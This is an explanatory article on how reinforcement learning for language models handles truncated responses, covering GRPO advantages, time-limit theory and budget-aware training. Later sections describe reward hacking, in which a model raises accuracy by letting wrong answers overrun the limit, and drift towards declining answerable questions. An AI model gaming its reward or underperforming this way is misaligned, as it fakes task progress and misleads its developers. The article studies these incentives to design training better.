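# How reinforcement learning on language models should treat unfinished responses

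## What is an unfinished response, and why must training decide what it is worth?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts. Each attempt receives a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the system so that attempts like the higher-scoring ones become more frequent. Developers apply it to large language models after the initial training on text, especially in mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is right.

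The training code limits how much a model may write. A response is unfinished, or truncated, when it hits that limit before the model ends it. It may break off in the middle of an equation, without reaching an answer. The response is still in the batch, so the code must either give it a value or leave it out. Leaving it out is a decision too, because the remaining responses are no longer a fair sample of what the model writes.

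### How a model stops writing

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Generation stops when the software draws a special end token. The model therefore assigns a probability to stopping at every step, and training can raise or lower that probability.

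Models have to learn to end their responses. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which rebuilds an early OpenAI system for summarising Reddit posts, describes a common mistake that prevents this. Training software needs all texts in a batch to have the same length, so programmers fill up the short ones with a padding token and set the code to ignore it. Many of them reuse the end token as padding. The code then ignores the real end tokens too, so the model gets no training in how to end a summary and often keeps writing.

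In training from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, a network that has learned to predict which responses people prefer. *Back to Basics* (2024) describes the usual formal setup, in which each token is an action and only the end token carries the reward model's score. A response without an end token therefore has no token to carry the score.

### Why there is a limit

A model may never generate the end token, so training sets a length limit, which is the largest number of tokens a response may have. This limit varies widely. The default in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of an open-source training library, is 256 tokens. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) allowed 1,024 for school and competition mathematics, and *DAPO* (Yu and colleagues, 2025) allowed 20,480.

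Memory is one reason to keep the maximum response length low. While a model writes, the hardware stores intermediate results for every token so far, and it must have room for at least one response of the maximum length. Yang, Li and Wen (2026), in *CTRL*, had trouble with this when they ran a standard training program and a standard text generator on the same consumer graphics cards. The generator could not hold a single maximum-length response with 40% of the memory or less, and the training program ran out of memory when the generator had more.

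The other is time, because a model must write its tokens one after another, whereas the update can process them in parallel. In *TAILROLL*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) found that generation took between 50% and 76% of each training step, with higher shares where responses were longer. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports shares from 64% to 82%, which grow as the length limit rises. In the simplest arrangement, no update can begin until the last response is done. On one of Gholipour and colleagues' workloads, the median response took 5 seconds, and in one step the longest took 94. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports a run with a limit of about 20,000 tokens in which processors spent, on average, half their time waiting for the slowest machine.

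How often responses hit the token limit depends mostly on the kind of model. Yang and colleagues measured this for Qwen3, a family of open models that can either answer directly or first write out a long chain of reasoning. On competition mathematics with a limit of 16,384 tokens, 19.1% of responses from the 8-billion-parameter reasoning version hit the limit, as did 13.8% from the 14-billion-parameter version. On short programming problems with half that limit, the figures were 10.3% and 7.1%. Versions that do not reason at length stayed at or below 0.3% even with the lower limit. The treatment of unfinished responses therefore hardly matters for those versions, but it affects many of the reasoning versions' responses, especially in mathematics.

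### From reward to advantage

The checker compares the final answer with a known one for mathematics and runs the code against tests for programming. *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common convention of giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Yu and colleagues use 1 and −1 instead.

Training adjusts the probability of a response according to its advantage, which is how much better or worse the response did than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The reward alone is not enough to determine this adjustment, because a correct answer is worth reinforcing when the model nearly always fails the problem but provides no new information when the model always solves it.

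Shao and colleagues found a cheap way to get a baseline, which they named group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several responses to the same prompt (64 in their experiments), and the average reward of this group serves as the baseline. The advantage of each response is

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a problem. Three are correct and score 1. Three are wrong and two run into the length limit, and these five score 0. The group mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.29 and each of the others has −0.77. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so any sound steps in the two unfinished responses get −0.77, as does everything in the wrong ones. If all eight responses had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and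 the model would learn nothing from the problem. The advantage is also only an estimate, and *OR Else* (2026) points out that it varies with the group's size, the spread of its rewards and even the convention for computing the standard deviation.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the older algorithm from which GRPO descends, gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from a partial response and is usually about as large as the model. The critic makes a prediction V after every token, and PPO uses the change in that prediction to calculate δ = r + γV(after) − V(before), where r is any reward that arrives with the token and γ, a discount on later rewards, is normally 1 for language models. If the prediction rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and no reward arrives with the token, δ is 0.2. A token's advantage is the sum of its own δ and those of the tokens after it,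 with weights that can shrink with distance. As Wolfe explains in *GRPO++*, the critic learns from the gap between its predictions and the actual rewards. Shao and colleagues dropped the critic because it uses a lot of memory and computation, and because a reward that arrives only at the last token makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. When a response is cut off at the length limit, a critic can still predict its final reward from that point, which a group average can't do.

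### What a zero can mean

A cut-off response usually contains no final answer, so the checker has nothing to compare with the correct one. If anything other than a correct answer scores zero (or −1), the response fails even though nobody decided that it should. Yu and colleagues object that this can punish sound reasoning merely for its length, giving the model a misleading signal about whether the reasoning was valid. A response can get this score for several different reasons, and the score does not distinguish bad reasoning from too little room to finish.

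The model may have been on its way to a correct answer when it reached the token limit. This is probably not rare, because on hard mathematics the limit often cuts off responses of ordinary length as well as unusually long ones. Yang, Li and Wen measured a median response of 8,519 tokens for the smaller reasoning model, and more than a tenth of all responses reached the limit, which was slightly less than twice that length. On problems from the AMC 12, an American school competition, Gholipour and colleagues found a median of 5,434 tokens under a limit of 8,192, and they note that a higher limit would have shown a wider spread.

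Or the problem may be too hard, and the model was trying one approach after another. More room might help, or might only lead to more failed approaches. Length and failure tend to go together, partly because of training itself. Wolfe reports research which found that wrong responses grow noticeably longer during GRPO training. One cause is that the original GRPO formula divides each response's contribution by its length, so a long wrong response is penalized less per token than a short one.

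In other cases the model is stuck in a loop. Yu and colleagues often found gibberish and repeated words in excessively long responses. Huang and colleagues give an example from a model without any fine-tuning. Given a post about a troubled relationship, it produces variations on a single sentence about partners who are or are not a good fit, until the text breaks off after "You're in a". No length limit would have been long enough to fix this response. The reward model scored it at −6.72, compared with 2.87 for the summary from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

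Agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a search engine or a command line, can also run out of steps or time. Hugging Face's trainer, for instance, can cap the number of turns in which an agent calls tools. Finally, the training system may stop a response on purpose. Gholipour and colleagues' scheduler ends the slowest response to a prompt once enough of the others have finished, so being stopped this way is only weak evidence about a response's quality.

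A response stuck in a loop gets the same reward as a proof that lacks only its last line, though someone who read the text could often tell them apart.

### The first rule, and the treatments now in use

Early work on training from human feedback gave unfinished responses a fixed low score. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) had the language model GPT-2 write summaries of up to 75 tokens, and gave −1 to any summary without a line break between tokens 55 and 75. A similar rule applied to story continuations that lacked a full stop in the right place. Huang, Liu and von Werra reproduced the original code in Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023). They explain that the reward model scores the text first, and the code then replaces the score with −1 if the full stop is missing. They suspect that OpenAI's 2020 summarisation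 system did the same to responses without an end token, which is known as the "EOS trick" (for "end of sequence"). One reason they give for the trick is that their reward model learned to score texts only at the end token, so its output for a text without one is meaningless and has to be replaced. The other is that the penalty encourages short responses. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses the same trick with a much harsher score, such as −10. A program that checks mathematics can validly judge any text to contain no correct answer, so only the wish for short responses is a reason to use the trick there.

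Training code today can penalise, mask, discard or bootstrap an unfinished response. Penalising means scoring the response as a failure, with a reward of zero or below, and training on it. Masking counts the response in the group baseline but excludes its tokens from the update. Discarding leaves it out of both. Bootstrapping replaces the missing outcome with an estimate, such as the critic's prediction at the point where the text broke off.

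Masking and discarding give different advantages to the responses that did finish. In the group of eight above, masking leaves the correct responses with an advantage of 1.29 and the wrong ones with −0.77. Discarding shrinks the group to six, half of them correct, so the advantages become 1 and −1.

Papers and software use words such as "mask", "filter" and "discard" inconsistently, so it is safer to check how the code handles the group mean and the update than to rely on the name. Yu and colleagues' "Overlong Filtering" masks the loss of truncated responses, but elsewhere in the same paper "filter out" means dropping whole prompts on which the model's responses were all correct or all wrong. Hugging Face's trainer has a setting, off by default, that excludes truncated responses from the loss, but its description does not specify whether they still count in the group mean. The same documentation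 calls a separate correction "masked importance sampling" and describes the samples it removes as "discarded". "Truncated" and "unfinished" are ambiguous too. Huang and colleagues mostly use "truncate" to mean deleting whatever follows a response's end token, which leaves a finished response. In papers on training infrastructure, an unfinished response is often one that is still being generated, which the system will set aside and resume at a later step.

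## Is the length limit part of the task or only a convenience of training?

Whether an unfinished response should get a zero depends on why the limit is there. People who train simulated robots faced this question before it came up for language models, because they also stop each attempt, or episode, after a set number of steps. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) distinguish limits that are part of the task from limits that are only a convenience of training.

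The limit may be part of the task. The agent then has to earn as much reward as it can in a fixed period, and nothing after that period counts. Running out of time is a real failure, and the agent needs the remaining time as part of its input because the best action can depend on how much is left.

The task may instead have no time limit, and developers stop episodes early only to give the agent many different starting points. The rewards the agent would have earned afterwards still count, but nobody observed them, so training has to use the estimated value of the last state in their place.

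The two cases call for different training of the critic. A critic learns by moving its prediction V for a state towards a target y, which the code computes one step later from the reward r and the next state s′. If the limit is part of the task:

- y = r when the episode ends for any reason, including the time limit
- y = r + γV(s′, time left) otherwise

If the limit serves only training:

- y = r when the task itself ends, for example because the robot falls over
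- y = r + γV(s′) otherwise, including at the time limit

A common mistake is to mix the two by treating the time limit as a real end without giving the agent the time left. The target for the same state then sometimes includes future rewards and sometimes doesn't, so the critic learns an average that is wrong in both cases.

### Three examples

Pardo and colleagues' simplest example, the "last moment" problem, has two states. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and every step there brings a penalty of 1. The best plan is to stay in A until the final step and then jump. An agent that can't see how much time is left can't tell the last step from the first, so its best fixed choice is to stay in A. If the limit were only a convenience of training, staying would be correct, because endless penalties would follow the jump.

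Their second example is a grid with a reward of 50 for reaching one corner and 20 for reaching the opposite one. Each move gives a reward of −1, staying put gives 0, and an episode lasts at most three steps from a random starting cell. Suppose the code treats the time limit as a real end and the agent can't observe the time. A cell next to the larger goal gets a value of 49. Two steps from that goal, one move in three is the last of the episode, and its target leaves out future reward. With a discount of 0.99, that cell's value is −1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × 49, or about 31. The same calculation gives about 20 at three steps from the goal and 12 at four. The agent can't cover four steps in a three-step episode, but because the value is positive, it sets out anyway and loses 3 without reaching the goal.

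An agent that receives the time left heads for the nearest goal if it can get there in time and otherwise stays where it is. An agent that bootstraps at the time limit heads for the larger goal, worth 50, from every cell, because value falls slowly with distance. The cell two steps from that goal is still worth −1 + 0.99 × 49, or about 47.5. Both agents train on three-step episodes, but the first behaves correctly if the limit is part of the task and the second if it is only a convenience of training.

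The third example is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When episodes lasted 300 steps and the agent's input included the time left, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, and would have fallen if the simulation had continued. An agent trained only on 200-step episodes, with bootstrapping at the limit, kept hopping for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, confirmed the benefit of bootstrapping with a different algorithm, over ten runs per setting. Bootstrapping helped most for the simulated robots that reached the time limit most readily.

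### "Terminated" and "truncated"

Much reinforcement learning software made the mistake easy. OpenAI Gym, long the standard interface between agents and simulated tasks, reported the end of an episode with a single signal called "done". Training code often computed the target as r + γ(1 − done)V(s′), which drops the estimated value of future rewards however the episode ended. *Handling Time Limits*, a Farama Foundation tutorial for Gym's successor Gymnasium, calls this incorrect. Since version 0.26 the interface has returned two signals, "terminated" and "truncated", and the correct target uses (1 − terminated).

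*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish counts as termination, the agent should drive as fast as it can, even if it would crash just after the line. If the finish counts as truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, which is slower but safer.

In Gymnasium, reaching a time limit that is part of the task counts as termination, and the tutorial adds that the agent must then be able to observe the remaining time. Papers on language models call any response that hits the length limit "truncated", whether the limit is part of the task or only a convenience of training. Someone who assumes the word means the same thing in both fields may bootstrap when the value after the cutoff should be zero, or use zero when they should bootstrap.

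### Which reading fits a language model?

A language model's reward usually comes only at the end and is not discounted. The target at the length limit is therefore 0 if the limit is part of the task, and the value estimate V(text so far) if it is not. A Hopper agent stopped after 200 steps has already received 200 steps of reward, and the estimate only adds to that. An unfinished response has received no reward, so its entire return depends on this choice. Without discounting, the choice also matters as much for the first token as for the last.

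GRPO uses final rewards instead of a critic's predictions. Pardo and colleagues point out that such methods avoid the false values of the grid example. These methods still cannot solve the last-moment problem without the time as an input. GRPO training that gives unfinished responses a reward of zero therefore treats the limit as part of the task, usually without telling the model what the limit is.

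A language model has more information about how much time has passed than the agent in state A, because its input includes everything it has written so far. Pardo and colleagues note that elapsed time is enough to work out the remaining time if the limit never changes. A model could therefore learn a fixed limit without being told what it is.

A model trained under a length limit can keep its responses short even after the limit is raised. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics with a limit of about 4,000 tokens and a reward of zero for responses without an answer. They then tested it on AIME, a hard American school competition. The trained model scored 34.8 percentage points higher than the original when both had 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points lower when both had 64,000. With the larger limit, its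 responses still averaged only about 5,000 tokens, compared with 27,300 for the original. The reversal appeared in all three training runs and in two other model families. The experiments cannot show whether the model represents the limit in some way or has simply shifted towards the shorter responses that earned rewards.

A reward of zero for an unfinished response is accurate if the same limit will apply in use. A control system with a deadline gains nothing from a late answer, and neither does a customer whose software discards everything after a fixed number of tokens. The model should then learn to leave room for its answer, and it should be told the limit.

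Often, though, the limit is there because memory and time are short during training, and users will later allow much longer responses. Aggarwal and Welleck, whose work on length control is described below, trained with 4,000 tokens and tested with 8,000 for this reason. In such cases, a reward of zero undervalues every response that would have reached a correct answer with more tokens, and there can be many of these. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that the original Qwen3.5-4B left 79% of its responses to their training problems unfinished at 8,000 tokens, but solved 77% of the problems when it had 64,000. Even if every response that finished within 8,000 tokens was correct, at least 56% of all responses, or about seven in ten of the unfinished ones, must have needed more than 8,000 tokens and been correct under the larger limit.

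Both readings lead to the same treatment of a response stuck in a loop, because its estimated value should be close to zero anyway. The choice between them also matters less where long reasoning adds little. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Qwen model trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens was only 2.2 points worse than the original at 64,000 and wrote less than half as much, a trade-off that a developer might well accept.

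### Telling the model its budget

When the limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues advise putting the remaining time in the agent's input. For a language model this could be a sentence in the prompt, but that alone does little. Zavidnyi and colleagues told the original Qwen model that it had a 4,000-token reasoning budget while actually allowing 64,000. Its average response shrank only from 27,300 to 23,400 tokens. A stated budget of 16,000 also gave 23,400, so the model hardly responded to the number. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) also reports that an explicit token budget does not reliably enforce the limit.

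Training can make the number matter. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added "Think for N tokens" to each problem, with N drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the reward

1 if correct (otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |N − actual length|.

A response that misses the requested length N by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3 in reward. A second version of the reward treats N as a maximum. A correct answer earns 0.5 if it uses exactly N tokens, more if it is shorter, and gradually less if it is longer. Aggarwal and Welleck avoided a hard cutoff in this version so that responses slightly over the limit would still provide a usable training signal.

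On mathematics, the average length of the exact version's responses came within about 3% of the request. Individual responses varied more, with a root-mean-square error of 18%, which 500 further training steps reduced to 10%. The average error was larger outside mathematics, at 21% on other reasoning tests and 41% on general knowledge. This control is accurate enough to set a typical response length, but not to guarantee that a response ends before a hard limit.

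L1 states the budget once, and the model has to track its own length. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *BudgetThinker*, instead insert special tokens at every eighth of the budget to mark how much is left. They first fine-tuned a model on examples with these markers, then trained it using GRPO with budgets that fell from 6,000 to 2,000 tokens, and finally with a mixture of all of them. Part of the reward depends on length, and that part drops to zero once a response exceeds its budget by a quarter. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 95.4% of the final model's responses ended within a budget of 4,000 tokens and 97.2% within 10,000. At 2,000 the share was 79.8%, down from 86.8% just before the mixed stage, so training with larger budgets seems to have made the model somewhat worse at staying within the smallest one.

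Varying the budget also complicates the baseline, since it would be unfair to compare a response limited to 500 tokens with the average of responses limited to 4,000. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) makes the baseline depend on the budget, which the model receives as a numerical input. *Hierarchical Budget Policy Optimization for Adaptive Reasoning* (2025) splits the responses to each problem into subgroups with different stated budgets, to keep long reasoning in training. When several problems share one budget, the model must also estimate how many tokens each will need. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) trains for this, but reports that the model can still underestimate and run out of tokens before it answers the last problem.

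The closest counterpart to the remedy of Pardo and colleagues is *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026), in which agents saw their total and remaining budget at every turn, in tokens, steps or calls to other software. Even with this information, an untrained 9-billion-parameter model given 36 steps solved only 37% of its tasks within budget. Training on task success alone helped somewhat, but compliance with the budget stayed weak. Rewards that depended on the budget generally did better, including at budgets not used in training, though no reward produced perfect compliance. Agents also made more software calls per turn when they had fewer steps, about 1.9 with 10 steps compared with about 1.5 to 1.6 with 32.

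Two of the rewards that Lamb and colleagues compared give zero to a run that exceeds its budget, and differ only in whether the code stops the run there. Stopping runs at the budget left agents an average of 7.56 percentage points behind the best method at each budget, while letting runs finish reduced the gap to 3.33 points. The likely reason is that when runs finish, the surplus steps stay in the training data, where the update can make them less likely. Generating those steps takes extra computation. A harsher reward of −1 for any overrun generally gave the best compliance, but agents solved fewer tasks within budget, with an average gap of 6.00 points. So even where the limit is part of the task, a hard cut during training may be a poor way to teach it.

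Some methods do not tell the model its budget. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning*, stop the reasoning after 1,000 tokens during training and reserve another 1,000 for the solution, so the model practises answering from incomplete reasoning. The result carried over to other budgets without further training. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) trains for performance across a range of thinking budgets and beat GRPO at all of them. A variant that optimised only for the largest budget also beat GRPO at every budget, so training across a range of budgets cannot fully explain the improvement.

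Stating the budget does not by itself prevent the loss that Zavidnyi and colleagues found. They also trained a model with its actual 4,000-token budget stated in every prompt. Tested with room for 64,000 tokens and no stated budget, it wrote 5,600 tokens on average and solved 52.2% of the AIME problems, compared with 76.1% for the original model. With the budget stated, it wrote 2,500 tokens and solved 38.3%. Because every training prompt stated the same budget, training did not reward the model for behaving differently without one. L1 was trained with varied budgets, but none above 4,000 tokens. Xu and colleagues report that its maximum-length version scored 27.1% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 41.0% for the model it was trained from, which had been trained with a limit of 24,000 tokens. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest training with several stated budgets, but they have not tested whether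 this would keep both the gains at short budgets and the benefit of long ones.

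## What does each treatment push the model to do?

When a length limit cuts off some responses, a model can raise its training reward in two ways. It can get more of its finished responses right, or it can finish more of them. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, wrote this as a formula while documenting how they trained a family of open reasoning models. For a given prompt, let q be the finishing rate, the share of responses that end within the limit, and let a be the accuracy among finished responses. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, then

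expected reward = q × a.

A model that finishes 60% of its responses and answers half of those correctly gets an average reward of 0.30. It can raise that to 0.40 by finishing 80% of its responses at the same accuracy, or by still finishing 60% and answering 67% of those correctly.

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) arrives at the same product from statistics, by treating correct and wrong completion as two competing events that can end a response. One of its examples shows all three outcomes on a single problem, finding the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. In one attempt, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. In another, it made an arithmetic slip, rejected 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. In a third, it was still testing 43 when it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens.

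Which responses finish depends on both the length limit and training, so accuracy among finished responses is measured on a changing group. This accuracy can rise because the model reasons better, or because responses that would have been wrong no longer finish.

### The weight on finishing

Write ∇q for the change in the model's parameters that raises q fastest, and ∇a for the one that raises a fastest. With a reward of zero for unfinished responses, the expected update follows the gradient of q × a, which by the product rule is

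q∇a + a∇q.

The first term improves accuracy and the second makes finishing more likely. He et al. observe only that both changes raise the reward. The other weights below come from an original extension of their formula, not a published result. They apply to a single prompt and, for now, leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation and by response length.

If an unfinished response earns −c and a finished wrong answer earns 0, the expected reward is qa − c(1 − q), and its gradient is q∇a + (a + c)∇q. If the code instead gives every unfinished response the same estimated value v, the expected reward is qa + v(1 − q), and its gradient is q∇a + (a − v)∇q.

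Masking and discarding are harder to analyze because they exclude unfinished responses from the update, which makes the baseline matter. Normally, subtracting the same baseline b from every reward leaves the expected update unchanged, since the effects of b cancel across all the responses a model could write (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*). If the update covers only finished responses, these effects no longer cancel, and they leave a term −b∇q that makes the model less likely to finish.

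Under masking, the baseline is the average over the whole group, which is qa in expectation, so the update becomes

q∇a + a∇q − qa∇q = q∇a + (1 − q)a∇q.

Under discarding, the baseline is the average over finished responses only, which is a. The two terms in ∇q cancel completely and q∇a remains.

| Treatment | Weight on raising accuracy | Weight on raising the finishing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise with reward 0 | q | a |
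| Penalise with reward −c | q | a + c |
| Mask | q | (1 − q)a |
| Discard | q | 0 |
| Bootstrap with a constant v | q | a − v |

Every treatment improves accuracy with the same weight, q. They differ only in how hard they push the model to finish.

Each of the other treatments has the same expected effect as the last row with a particular estimate v. A zero reward corresponds to v = 0 and a penalty to v = −c. Masking corresponds to v = qa, the model's average reward when unfinished attempts count as failures. Discarding corresponds to v = a, the average reward of finished responses. Leaving a response out of the update therefore implies an estimate of its reward, and the estimate implied by discarding is fairly generous if long responses tend to be wrong.

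Which guess is appropriate depends on whether the limit is part of the task. Gholipour and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for gradients in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of efficient training methods. They write that training on truncated responses can give a correct gradient for the task with the limit, but generally not for the task without it.

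### One group under five treatments

For example, in a group of eight responses with three correct, two wrong and three unfinished, the finishing rate is 5/8 and the accuracy among finished responses is 3/5. The table shows the advantages GRPO computes after dividing by the standard deviation, except in the last column, which applies the formulas above before that division.

| Treatment | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished | Weight on finishing |
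|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | 0.6 |
| Mask | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Discard | +0.82 | −1.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward −1 | +1.15 | 0 | −1.15 | 1.6 |
| Estimate 0.5 | +1.12 | −1.44 | −0.16 | 0.1 |

If an unfinished response gets a reward of zero, it has the same advantage as a wrong answer, −0.77, so the update discourages both equally. But a hurried guess is sometimes right, which gives the model a slight incentive to guess near the length limit rather than be cut off.

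The weight on finishing is a, so the push to finish is strongest on problems where the model's finished answers are usually right, and it disappears where they are always wrong. But all problems share the same parameters, so a habit of writing less could carry over from easy problems, where a model can safely be brief, to hard ones. The weights also don't measure how fast q and a can change. Writing less is probably easier to learn than reasoning better, and in He and colleagues' training the early gains came mainly from finishing more often.

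### Penalties and wrong answers

A reward of −1 for unfinished responses lowers the average reward, which raises the advantage of wrong answers. In the example the average is exactly zero, so wrong answers get an advantage of 0 and training no longer discourages them. If one of the three correct responses had been wrong instead, the average would have been negative, each wrong answer would have had an advantage of +0.16, and training would have made wrong answers more likely. This happens whenever c(1 − q) is larger than qa, that is, on problems where the model often overruns and seldom succeeds.

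Some developers choose such a penalty deliberately. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives −1 to responses that exceed the limit and treats them as worse failures than wrong answers, because about 10% of the model's responses in preliminary experiments contained excessive repetition. The penalty is reasonable for a response stuck in a loop, since almost any way of stopping is an improvement.

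A treatment's effect depends on the gap between the reward for a wrong answer and the reward for an unfinished response. A system that gives −1 to both is using the zero-reward treatment on a different scale. *DAPO* uses a true penalty in its final recipe, which gives −1 for a wrong answer and subtracts another 1 if the response is too long. On a scale where a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns 1, that penalty is c = 0.5.

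### Masking, discarding and the option to overrun

Masking replaces the unfinished responses' advantage of −0.77 with 0. The model is still pushed to finish, because the correct responses all finished and their positive advantages outweigh the negative advantages of the wrong answers. Compared with giving unfinished responses zero reward, masking multiplies the push to finish by 1 − q, where q is the fraction of responses that finish. It therefore keeps 90% of the push when 10% of responses finish and 5% when 95% do.

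Masking gives a model less incentive to finish than a zero reward does. A zero reward updates the model in the direction that raises q × a, where q is the share of responses that finish and a is the accuracy among those. Masking instead raises q × a × e^(−q). Suppose a model finishes every response to some problem and gets 60% of them right. With a zero reward, training would let the finishing rate fall to 80% only if accuracy among finished responses rose to 75%, which would keep the overall success rate at 60%. With masking, a rise to 61.4% is enough. So once most responses finish, masking can favour a small gain in accuracy even if many more responses go unfinished. Experiments are consistent with this. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that responses grew faster towards the limit when more of the truncated ones were masked. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) got better results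 from masking at a limit of 8,000 tokens but from penalising at 32,000.

Implementations also differ in how they average the update. *Video-o3* (2026), which trains a model to search long videos for clues, keeps unfinished runs in the group average but divides the summed update by the number of runs that finished. This multiplies both weights by roughly 1/q, so the balance between accuracy and finishing stays the same, but problems with few finished runs count for more.

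Discarding unfinished responses removes the remaining push to finish. In the example, a wrong answer gets −1.22 and an unfinished response gets 0, so a response heading for a wrong answer scores higher if it runs past the limit. If both wrong responses had done so, accuracy among finished responses would have risen from 60% to 100% without any more correct answers. The update follows ∇a, so it can raise accuracy among finished responses this way as well as through better reasoning. Because q has a weight of zero, nothing in the update counters a fall in the finishing rate.

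He et al. regard the behaviour they saw when discarding unfinished responses as reward hacking, in which a model improves its score without getting better at the task. In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the practitioner kalomaze similarly argues that leaving out samples that could have occurred in real use biases the baseline, and would rather keep truncated responses as failures. This objection is convincing only if users will face the same limit as in training.

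Discarding unfinished responses also wastes information about stopping. Suppose six of eight responses to an easy problem are correct and two overrun the length limit. Once the two are discarded, the remaining six all score the same, so the model learns nothing from them. Giving the two a reward of zero instead would train the model to finish.

### When the estimate is too high

In the example, an estimate of 0.5 gives the unfinished responses an advantage of −0.16, while an estimate of 0.7 gives them +0.16, so training makes running over the limit more likely. The sign changes when the estimate v equals a, which is 0.6 here. A single constant for all problems will be below a on the easy ones and above a on the hard ones, so on the hard ones the model will learn to keep writing until it reaches the limit.

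That is the right lesson if users will allow longer responses and the unfinished ones really would have succeeded 70% of the time. Problems arise when the estimate of that success rate is too high.

Research on abstention suggests how far such an incentive can go. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied training in which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses points and declining to answer earns 0. If answering every question loses points on average, the model can drift towards declining everything, including questions it could get right, because the same parameters handle all the questions. In a live test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model took no more than ten update steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. By an estimate above, overrunning is likewise a safe outcome that scores better than an average attempt. The drift towards overrunning might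 well be slower, since a model can decline in one sentence but has to write thousands of tokens to overrun.

A higher value for the third outcome also raises the group average, which lowers the advantage of correct answers. In the example, that advantage falls from 1.29 with a zero reward to 1.12. *TIAR* (2026) identifies this problem for abstention on hard questions, where correct answers are rare and valuable, and reports a 0.76% loss of accuracy from building the higher value directly into the reward. In the example, however, the advantage of wrong answers falls further, from −0.77 to −1.44. This widens the gap between right and wrong answers, so the lower advantage for correct answers does not by itself mean the model learns less about accuracy.

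In practice, the estimate is rarely constant. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), for instance, computes advantages for unfinished responses using a critic, whose predictions depend on the text so far. The expected update then has a third term, (1 − q)∇v, where v is now the average estimate for unfinished responses. This term pushes the model towards unfinished text that the critic rates highly, which helps if the high ratings go to promising reasoning but does harm if they go to text that only looks promising.

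### What the two divisions change

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that GRPO's divisions by the standard deviation and by response length both bias training, and proposes a version of the algorithm without them.

When unfinished responses get zero reward, dividing by the standard deviation doesn't distort the balance between accuracy and finishing. Bay and Yearick show that when rewards take only two values, the division changes how much each problem counts but not the direction of its update. In a large group, the division multiplies the weight of a problem the model solves 5% of the time by a factor about 2.3 times as large as for one it solves half the time.

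Penalties and estimates introduce a third reward value, and dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel their size. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) prove this in *EchoSpec* for search agents that lose points for wrong answers and get 0 for abstaining. The same algebra covers a group with no correct answers in which wrong responses earn 0 and unfinished ones earn −c. With five wrong and three unfinished responses, each wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.77 and each unfinished response −1.29, whether c is 0.01 or 10. If c is 0, all the advantages are 0. On problems that the model never solves, a small penalty for unfinished responses therefore rewards wrong answers as strongly as a large one. In the *EchoSpec* experiments, a penalty of only 0.1 for wrong answers drove abstention on answerable questions to between 61% and 79% within 50 training steps. Subtracting the mean without dividing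 restored the intended effect of the penalty's size.

Estimates have a similar problem when few responses finish. Che and colleagues analyze a group with one answer among abstentions, and their result also applies to one finished response among seven unfinished ones. For any v between 0 and 1, the finished response gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong. Finishing is therefore rewarded on average only if a is above one half, whatever v the developer chose. *DLER* (2025) finds that truncation also makes GRPO's advantages more variable and more biased, and computes the standard deviation over the whole batch to reduce this.

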